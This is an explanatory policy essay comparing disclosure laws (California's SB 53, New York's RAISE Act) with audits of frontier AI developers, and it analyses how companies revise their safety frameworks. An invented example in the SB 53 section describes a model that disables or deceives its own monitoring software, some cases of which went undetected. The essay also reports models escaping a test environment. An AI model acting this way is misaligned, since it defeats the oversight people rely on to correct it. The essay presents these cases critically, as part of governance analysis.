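# Published safety frameworks or government audit: which governs frontier AI better?

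## Published frameworks, audits and licences: how each is meant to work

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each law defines them differently, usually by the computing power used to train a model or by the company's revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Lawmakers single out these companies because of catastrophic risk, which here means large-scale harm such as mass casualties or very large property damage from one incident. The usual example is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon step by step.

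Outsiders struggle to find out whether a given model can do that, because the developer holds the model and the test results and employs many of the people who can interpret them. Some laws therefore require developers to publish their own safety rules and send the state a short summary of their risk assessments. Others give a regulator or an auditor access to the evidence itself, and a few let an authority keep a model off the market.

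### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a developer's own document setting out which dangers it tests for, what level of danger triggers action, and what it will then do. Its core is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, gives the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the company delays release or further development until they are. Here is an invented example, from an imaginary developer, Northlake:

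> If untrained volunteers using our model complete a harmless exercise that simulates growing a pathogen more than one time in three, we will not release the model until an outside team has spent three weeks trying to get this kind of help from it and failed.

Northlake chose nearly everything in that sentence, including one in three rather than one in five, and the three weeks. It will also choose the outside team. It chose the test too, which is hard to get right. As Karnofsky explains, the ideal experiment would give untrained people a model and basic equipment and tell them to build and release a weapon, but nobody can run that. Developers mostly use substitutes that are easier to run, such as question-and-answer tests. These are also easier than the real task, so a low score is reassuring but a high score is only weak evidence that the model could help with a weapon. A model can also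 score low because the testers prompted it badly, or high because it had memorised similar questions. Two honest companies could therefore make Northlake's promise, test the same model and reach different answers.

Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to publish them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. All twelve developers described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions under which they would halt development.

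### From publication to licensing

Oversight of these companies comes in six forms, here in rough order of strength.

| Form | Who sees the evidence | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | The developer; readers see what it chooses to release | Customers, investors, insurers, journalists and researchers |
| Compulsory publication | The developer; the law fixes which topics it must cover in public | The same readers, and a public enforcer if the developer breaks the law |
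| Summary to government | The developer; a public body receives a short account without the underlying evidence | That public body, within whatever powers it has |
| Third-party audit | An outside private body with access to non-public information | The developer's board, readers of the audit report, and a regulator if the law gives it a role |
| Government audit | A public authority that can demand documents or test the model | The authority, through whatever orders or fines the law allows |
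| Licensing | An authority, before training or release | The authority, by refusing permission |

Northlake's position is different in each row. Under voluntary publication, it can publish a promise and withdraw it a month later. A law such as California's SB 53 requires Northlake to keep its promise, though Northlake still writes it. If Northlake sends the government a summary, an official learns that it rates the danger as low but doesn't see the volunteers' scores, which an auditor would see. Under licensing, Northlake has to wait for a decision on its application.

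*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes disclosure, which informs the public, from registration, which informs the government. Summaries given to government fall under registration. Receiving a document does not amount to checking it in either case.

The table ranks the arrangements by legal power, not by how much the overseer knows. An authority can grant a licence based only on a well-completed form, while a private auditor with full access to the company may know far more than any ministry but have no power to stop anything. Licensing also needs the most groundwork. It requires a dedicated agency and agreed standards for testing before release, which would take months or years to set up, according to *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford HAI policy brief on the same research.

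### How disclosure changes conduct

Publication on its own forbids nothing. The hope is that readers of the disclosure will reward or punish the company in the market, and that the company will change in response. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes this mechanism as an "action cycle". A law compels a company to release information. Users notice it, work out what it means for them and change what they do. The company then notices the change, works out what it means for the company, and responds. The paper's simplest case is restaurant hygiene grades. Diners see a C in the window and eat elsewhere, so the owner cleans the kitchen. The owner has to work out from the loss of customers what to change, whereas a conventional safety standard would specify what to clean.

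The cycle can fail at any step, and with frontier AI the problems start at publication. Fung and colleagues envisage regularly updated facts in a common format that allows comparison, whereas a safety framework consists largely of intentions, in a format that each company designs for itself. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the leading developers' newer frameworks were fuller but had "weak teeth". Some still lacked genuinely independent audits, a clear account of who decides, or numerical thresholds, which leaves some real commitments less precise than Northlake's "one in three".

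Readers also have to understand what is published. Fung and colleagues find that people use new information when it serves their goals, reaches them as they are making a choice, and is something they can understand. Few buyers of an AI model could tell whether Northlake's mock exercise was a fair test. Brundage and colleagues add that public documents rarely reveal the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Ratings by outside groups help, but they replace the reader's judgement with the rater's. They can also mislead. When American factories had to publish their toxic emissions, journalists ranked the factories by the weight of chemicals released, which gave managers a reason to reduce that weight rather than the danger.

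For catastrophic risk, getting readers to act on what a company publishes is probably the weakest step. A customer needs an alternative to switch to and a reason to switch. A bank choosing a coding assistant gains nothing for itself by picking the model that would be less useful to a bioterrorist. Investors have a better reason to care, since a disaster could ruin the company they own. So do insurers, although Brundage and colleagues report that some exclude AI harms from their coverage. Employees and researchers can report a company that breaks its published commitments, but only if they are in a position to see the breach.

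The last step is the company's response. A developer's sales figures look much the same whether it loses customers over safety or over price. Even a developer that reads the signal correctly may choose the easiest response. Fung and colleagues describe factories that achieved "paper" reductions in pollution by changing how they estimated it, and Northlake could change "one in three" to "one in two". Frameworks change often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of these documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them since February 2026. Revisions need not weaken a framework, and one from 2023 would by now be badly out of date, but anyone who relied on one version has to keep reading the new ones.

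Disclosure can still work despite these breaks, in two ways. First, companies often act before anyone reads what they publish, because the fear that somebody will read it is enough. Some manufacturers promised deep cuts in toxic emissions almost a year before the first figures came out. Second, lawmakers may use what a company publishes this year to decide what to require next year, even if no customer ever reads it. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) nevertheless argue in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that disclosure succeeds only if the information enters the everyday decisions of both its users and the company.

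### What an audit needs

An audit relies on an auditor who is well placed to check a developer, rather than on many readers who are not. Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should verify the developer's claims and evaluate its systems and practices against an outside standard. For Northlake, the auditor would check whether the volunteers scored what the company reported, and then whether the exercise was a good test. Four conditions must hold for this to work.

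An auditor needs access to the model and the company's records, but Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only use a model as ordinary customers do, without seeing its inner workings or those records. They propose four levels of assurance, ranging from level one, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to level four, where the auditor can rule out deliberate deception on anything that matters. The best existing work reached level one. They recommend level two as a near-term goal for the leading developers and judge levels three and four not yet feasible. An auditor working at today's levels can catch errors and some false claims, but cannot guarantee that a determined company has hidden nothing.

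AI expertise is scarce, especially in government. Fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022, according to a figure cited by Guha and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues treat this shortage as a reason to leave most auditing to private bodies, while the state sets minimum standards, accredits auditors and punishes negligent ones. They also prefer not to concentrate power over AI in any single institution. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have a stake in who does the auditing.

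Private auditing has most often failed because auditors lacked independence. An auditor that depends on fees from a few large clients has reason to please them, as the collapse of the energy company Enron showed in financial auditing. AI evaluators depend on developers for access as well as money, and developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Proposed remedies include public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and developer, and standard contracts that stop a company from shopping for a lenient auditor. A government auditor avoids the problem of fees but may still face political pressure.

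An audit's findings must also have consequences. If no standard defines a pass and nobody has to act on a fail, the audit report is just another published document, like the framework. Developers change their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Without such safeguards, a company can produce the document an audit requires and carry on as before, as it can with a published framework.

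### The case for each approach

The case for starting with disclosure is that people, and governments especially, do not yet know which rules would work. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so on this argument the law should let them design their own precautions but require them to show their reasoning, so that the state can learn from it. Karnofsky similarly argues that companies can try out if-then commitments and find the faults before a regulator makes them binding. Governments have often chosen disclosure in this position, and Weil, Graham and Fung observe in *Targeting Transparency* that they turn to it when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. An agency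 short of AI specialists can at least require a company to publish its framework, and the company can rewrite it in weeks when a new danger appears.

The case for audit begins with the public's inability to check what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from an advocacy group, objects that enforcement of a publication law depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of an attorney general. All three tend to come late, which may be too late to help with a catastrophic risk. The market will not fill the gap either, because most of the people who would die in an engineered epidemic are not Northlake's customers and cannot press it to change by refusing to buy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that developers bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create.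 When a company can pass most of the damage to other people, someone acting on their behalf has to see the evidence.

The two camps are closer than their names imply. Singer and colleagues want government bodies to verify companies' claims, an approach they trace to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which applied the motto "trust but verify" to frontier AI. Conrad Stosz, of the AI research organisation Transluce, worked on both their report and the one by Brundage and colleagues. Much of the dispute is about whether a state can safely begin with publication and build the checking later, or whether publication without checking would falsely reassure people in the meantime.

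### Five questions for the cases

1. **Who sees the evidence?** Raw test results, internal records and the model itself count as evidence. A developer's description of them is a claim.
2. **Who checks it?** The checker has to know enough to find a fault, and to be able to report one without losing its income or its access.
3. **What follows a failure?** A developer can break its own framework, lie about its results, or keep every promise in a framework too weak to prevent harm. A law may punish one of these and ignore the others.
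4. **How fast does the system adapt?** The researchers behind the action cycle warn, on the Transparency Policy Project's *Research & Publications* page, that static disclosure rules can become obsolete. Audit standards and licence conditions can age in the same way, and a framework that its author can rewrite at will has the opposite fault.
5. **What does it cost, and who pays?** Audits become more expensive as the assurance rises, and if only careful companies buy them, careless ones gain an advantage. Licensing can shut out smaller developers and useful safety research, leaving the market to a handful of rich firms.

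## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: publish a framework, send the state a summary

Before 2026, a frontier developer in the United States could ignore a promise in its safety framework without breaking any law written for frontier AI. California's SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, changed that for the largest companies. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. New York's RAISE Act, short for Responsible AI Safety and Education, copies much of SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027.

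### Who has to publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties and all of the fines apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that misleads the public about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the penalty clause does not mention smaller developers.

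The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the revenue test lets off small companies with dangerous models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also warned against thresholds based on company size. Legislators wanted to spare smaller firms the burden, but wrote into the act that these firms may need a separate law later.

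A large developer's framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the protections that follow, the decision to release, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using a model internally. Under the statute, the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A developer that never hires outside assessors could presumably say so and comply. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), likewise says the bill sets no particular standard and that developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

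When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report lists basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. It can include all this in the system card, the technical document that leading developers already publish with a new model.

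A model can be dangerous before its release, because a company's own engineers may work with it for months before anyone outside sees it. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

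### One risk assessment, from the file to the public

Suppose that Northlake, the imaginary developer, has let its engineers use a new model for three months to write and run code. Its safety team gives the model 500 tasks to test whether it would interfere with the software that monitors it. In 15 of them, the model switches the monitor off or feeds it false information. The monitor raises no alarm in nine of those cases, and the team discovers them only by reading the logs. One researcher writes a memo arguing that the tasks were too short to show what the model would do over a week of work. Management reads everything and rates the risk as low.

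Northlake's file now holds 500 logs, the counts, the memo and the rating. Its summary for the state might read:

> Northlake tested whether its model would circumvent internal monitoring. Interference was rare and occurred under artificial conditions. We assess the catastrophic risk from internal use as low.

Nothing in the summary is false, but it replaces 15 in 500 with "rare" and omits the nine missed cases and the memo. SB 53 does not specify the summary's length or contents, and it does not require Northlake to keep the logs. The law calls for a summary of "any assessment" the company has made, so a company that tests less has less to send, as long as its framework didn't promise more testing.

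Few people will read the summary. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply. California's act requires the office to review every incident report a developer files, but does not require it to review the risk summaries. The act also allows the office to share incident and whistleblower reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government, but does not mention the summaries. An official who wondered what "rare" meant could ask Northlake, but the act does not require Northlake to show the logs.

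An account of how a model got past a monitor could help an attacker, which is a decent reason to keep such material from the public. The trade groups feared that even the summaries would attract cybercriminals and foreign governments. These concerns explain the secrecy, but they don't explain why the state should receive so little information.

In the summer Northlake releases the model and publishes its transparency report. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made assessments of internal use public, but the final amendments removed that requirement, according to the Assembly committee. The report will therefore describe the tests Northlake ran for release, such as its pathogen exercise, and may leave out the monitoring test. The state gets no private report on the release tests, so officials read the same summary as everyone else. If Northlake had kept the model for its own use, it would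 not have had to publish a report on it.

A company may also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. These rules are sensible, but they apply only to what Northlake put in the document. Northlake writes the summary itself, so it can leave a number out without having to justify the omission.

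From January 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor a yearly report on critical safety incidents, with the details anonymised and combined. A model that deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception does not count as an incident, so Northlake's 15 cases would not appear in the report. The attorney general will produce a similar report on whistleblowers, but no yearly report covers the risk summaries.

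### What the law punishes, and who could report it

A large developer that breaks its own framework, fails to file a required document or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A developer does not break the law by having a weak framework, as long as it follows it.

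A $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The trade groups called it excessive for what might be "a possible paperwork error", and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes before any penalty. The publicity of a lawsuit may matter more than the amount, though that is only a guess so far.

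SB 53's ban on misleading statements comes closest to covering the missing evidence. A prosecutor could argue that Northlake misled the state by writing "rare" and leaving out the nine cases its monitor missed. Northlake would reply that it wrote in good faith and that its description was reasonable, which is a complete defence under the act. But no one would bring the case unless the attorney general learned of the nine misses, and the summary contains no hint of them.

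Someone inside the company would have to report the problem, and SB 53 protects employees who do so if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any director accused in a report. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

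Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report lawbreaking. *The California Report* had pointed out that this leaves a gap, because a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy might be doing something dangerous but legal. SB 53 closes the gap for large developers by making the breach itself illegal, so employees outside the risk teams can report it too, under California's general whistleblower law. This is probably the most useful check in the act, because of the people it protects, only employees can see the file.

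The act's whistleblower protection still has gaps. Whoever wrote Northlake's memo thinks a test was badly designed. That violates nothing, so the act would protect the writer only if they believed the danger was specific and substantial. The final amendments also removed contractors, so an outside tester hired by Northlake is not protected. The act also doesn't protect an employee who goes to a journalist.

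### How the audits disappeared

California came close to a much stricter law in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have applied to models that exceeded the same computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the model down completely. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They would have had to hire an outside auditor to check their compliance, against standards that a new state board would help set, and the attorney general could have demanded unredacted records. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for repeat offences.

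Newsom vetoed it. He wrote in his veto message that rules for only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting and was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. He was objecting to the bill's scope and evidence, not to auditing. His first objection applies equally to SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue threshold.

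After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice, and they produced *The California Report* in June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then revised SB 53 to follow their recommendations. The revised bill still required audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis of *SB 53* described yearly third-party checks on whether each developer complied with its own protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. In September 2025, amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents removed the audit requirement.

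| Provision | SB 53 earlier in 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summary to the state |
| Contractors who blow the whistle | Protected | Not protected |
| Changes to which companies the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

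The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* counts compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement among the most controversial parts of SB 1047. Critics had called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source models, but neither objection applies to an audit of whether a company follows its own document. A better objection to such an audit was that too few competent auditors existed, but the 2030 start date had already addressed that.

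### "Trust but verify"

*The California Report* argues for starting with disclosure by comparing AI developers with the tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. The Brookings Institution describes the disclosures the law requires as information infrastructure for future policy. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the laws of California, New York and Illinois, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

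Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told legislators that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models would face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes and disclosures to keep up with rivals. A careful company benefits from a law that stops others from undercutting it. Anthropic also described the bill's requirements as practices that it and many of its competitors already followed. That made the law easy to accept, and it suggests that SB 53 was written more to preserve existing conduct than to improve it.

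All this supports the "trust" half of the motto. *The California Report* also warned, "Transparency alone is insufficient", and called for independent verification of what developers say. It based the warning on the same tobacco companies, which distorted public understanding even where evidence was available. The legislature adopted the report's advice on publication, incident reporting and whistleblowers, then removed the audit requirement.

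A year after SB 53 passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues present the law as an example of "trust but verify", but the statute seems to give the state little power to verify. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incidents after they happen. The attorney general can sue and seek documents through the court, but only after something has aroused suspicion. Singer and colleagues say that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and they treat basic matters, such as how detailed a framework should be, as open. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser to the project is now at OpenAI.

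Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that objects to relying on tips and press reports, criticizes SB 53 for more than its lack of systematic verification. The act sets no minimum for what a framework must promise, so a company could announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk because it considers the danger unimportant. The group also objects that the act doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already in use. A developer whose framework promises to act on such a discovery must keep that promise or face a fine, but developers can limit this duty by promising less.

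The group was arguing against SB 53 as a model for federal law, and some of its complaints matter less in California. It worries that Congress would take years to update an outdated definition, whereas California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and will get annual advice from the Department of Technology on whom the law should cover. But the lack of verification is as serious in a state law as it would be in a federal one. Newsom seems to have recognized the limits of the law he signed, saying that it "does a little, not enough".

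### What the Midas Project could see

Outsiders can try to check compliance if the state does not. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies and supported SB 53 in the legislature, has twice accused OpenAI of violating that law.

In February 2026, Midas accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the extra safeguards that the company's main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, calls for when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework. It said the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. OpenAI conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", and had explained the intended meaning in the safety report published with the model.

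An outsider could not resolve the dispute any further. Part of it is about what a sentence means, and OpenAI, which wrote the sentence, gave a reading that favoured itself in the same document that announced the release. The rest is about whether GPT-5.3-Codex can work alone for long periods. OpenAI ran the tests, and readers have only its description of the results. An auditor could have examined the tests and asked what OpenAI's staff had understood the sentence to mean before the model was ready.

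In September 2026 Midas made a stronger complaint. OpenAI had published a second document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. In it the company promised to assess every new model for four dangers: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and each tier had its own protections. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tier for any of them.

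OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under the older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. It said the newer document explains how those practices match particular regulatory requirements. Midas replied in effect that they do not match, because the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission was awkward because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

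Based on the published text, Midas seems to have the stronger argument. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise, at release, the assessments it made under its framework. Either OpenAI assigned tiers and omitted them from reports that should have included them, or it assigned none and did not follow its framework. The company's best defence is that its Preparedness testing was the promised assessment under another name, but that does not account for loss of control.

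The complaint worked because anyone can search a system card for a missing heading. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which of the two failures occurred, or how dangerous the models are. If the company had printed "Loss of control: tier 1" in each document, Midas would have had nothing to complain about, and no reader could have judged whether tier 1 was right. Outsiders can also catch a company breaking a promise only if the promise is specific. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the founder of Midas. A developer that has watched this dispute may well choose vaguer promises.

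The attorney general decides what happens next. SB 53 lets members of the public report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but it creates no procedure for complaints that a company has broken its framework, and no deadline for answering them. The act doesn't specify how to count violations, so OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if each of the three releases counted as one violation, or $12 million if each missing tier counted separately.

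### New York adds a regulator

New York's legislators originally went further than California's. The RAISE Act they passed in 2025 required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. A court could therefore have found a framework inadequate even if the company had followed it fully. According to the law firm Davis Polk, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

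The RAISE Act now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* reports that the maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

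New York also requires large developers to register by filing a statement that identifies the business, and they must pay $1,000 for each day they fail to file. California has no register, so it has to work out for itself which companies have crossed the thresholds. New York's registrations go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Davis Polk notes that the office will enforce some of the law's provisions and the attorney general will enforce others.

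The office's most important power is to make rules. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it may adopt whatever regulations it needs to put the act into effect. California twice considered similar powers and dropped them, first for the board in SB 1047 and then for the attorney general, who could have adjusted which developers SB 53 covers. New York's office could plausibly use its power to specify what a summary must contain, and so require Northlake to write "15 in 500" instead of "rare". It could hardly use that power to create an audit, which the legislature did not include, so even a summary with the right numbers would still be Northlake's account of its own tests.

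*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful, and their convergence as more important. That convergence could give New York's rules more influence than the state's size suggests. A developer will probably prefer to write one framework that satisfies both states, so if New York's office demands more detail, Californians are likely to read it too.

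## What companies changed in their published frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, but the developer may rewrite that framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification. A published commitment therefore restrains a company only if it is specific enough for a violation to be identified, and if the company faces consequences for changing it. Customers, journalists and legislators can't impose those consequences if they never hear about the change.

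### How much the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They gave more credit for "we will" than for "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Such a young industry was bound to score badly by the standards of nuclear power, but a company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written under each criterion would score 54 percent, so most of them could promise much more without inventing anything.

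Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for kinds of danger nobody has listed yet. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both the likelihood and severity of a disaster. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability at which it would stop. For the danger that a model escapes human control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

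These scores apply to documents and are best read as a measure of how much an outsider could hold each company to. A company that set a danger threshold absurdly high could still earn credit for having one. A company can also break a well-written promise. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally contains them. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third.

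Two companies loosened their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were still scoring them. xAI had committed to having outside teams test its safeguards, but revised its framework to say only that it "may" give such teams unredacted documents. Google DeepMind had named three internal councils that oversaw its decisions, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". The researchers found no clear justification for either change. They noted that without one, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

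### Counting silent revisions

A company makes a silent revision when it materially changes a published commitment and does not identify the change in its own account of the revision. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how common these changes are. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 versions of the same twelve companies' frameworks, nine companion documents, and the changelogs and blog posts in which the companies explained their revisions. By September 2026, six of the twelve had replaced the texts that SaferAI scored.

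Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may". Zhu looked for each old commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. New commitments counted as additions.

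A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly the company binds itself
- what it will disclose
- what happens as a result

In Northlake's promise about its pathogen exercise, replacing "one in three" with "one in two" would change the threshold, replacing "an outside team" with "our safety team" would change who acts, and replacing "will not release" with "may delay releasing" would change the strength of the promise. Correcting a spelling mistake or renumbering the section would not count.

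Zhu classified each material change by what a reader would learn about it from the company's changelog alone. Suppose Northlake raises its threshold to one in two. If its changelog reads "We raised the score at which our pathogen test triggers extra checks", the change is announced. If it reads "We updated the trigger for our pathogen test", the change is partly announced, because readers learn that the trigger changed but not whether the commitment became stricter or looser. If the changelog mentions only a clearer layout, the change is silent.

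Partly announced changes could reasonably go on either side of the line, so Zhu calculated two rates. Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *P* the number partly announced and *S* the number on which the company's account gives the reader nothing:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{S + P}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{lenient rate} = \frac{S}{M}$$

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company.

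| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
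| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

On the strict reading, 252 of the 392 changes were silent, and on the lenient reading, 118 were. These figures exclude the other four revisions, all by xAI, which made 88 material changes and published no account of any of them. Zhu left these revisions out because there was no explanation to check for omissions.

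For Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0, the strict count is 58 of 86 changes (27 + 31), or 67 percent, and the lenient count is 27, or 31 percent. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another moved security audits to a separate compliance document, and Anthropic did not mention the move in its account.

Longer explanations did not help much. By Zhu's count, Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind explained version 3.1 in 358 and had the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions. Companies that listed more separate changes tended to do better, though eight revisions are too few to measure that relationship well.

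### Which way the commitments moved

Across all twelve revisions, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments. They weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them, or 75 percent. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, but excluding those cases only lowers the figure to 70 percent. Companies also added 173 commitments.

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict reading, they were silent about 130 of 187 weakenings (70 percent) and 28 of 54 strengthenings (52 percent), and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33 percent for weakenings and 30 percent for strengthenings. Companies were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakened commitment as that of a strengthened one, but less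 likely to tell readers which way the commitment had changed.

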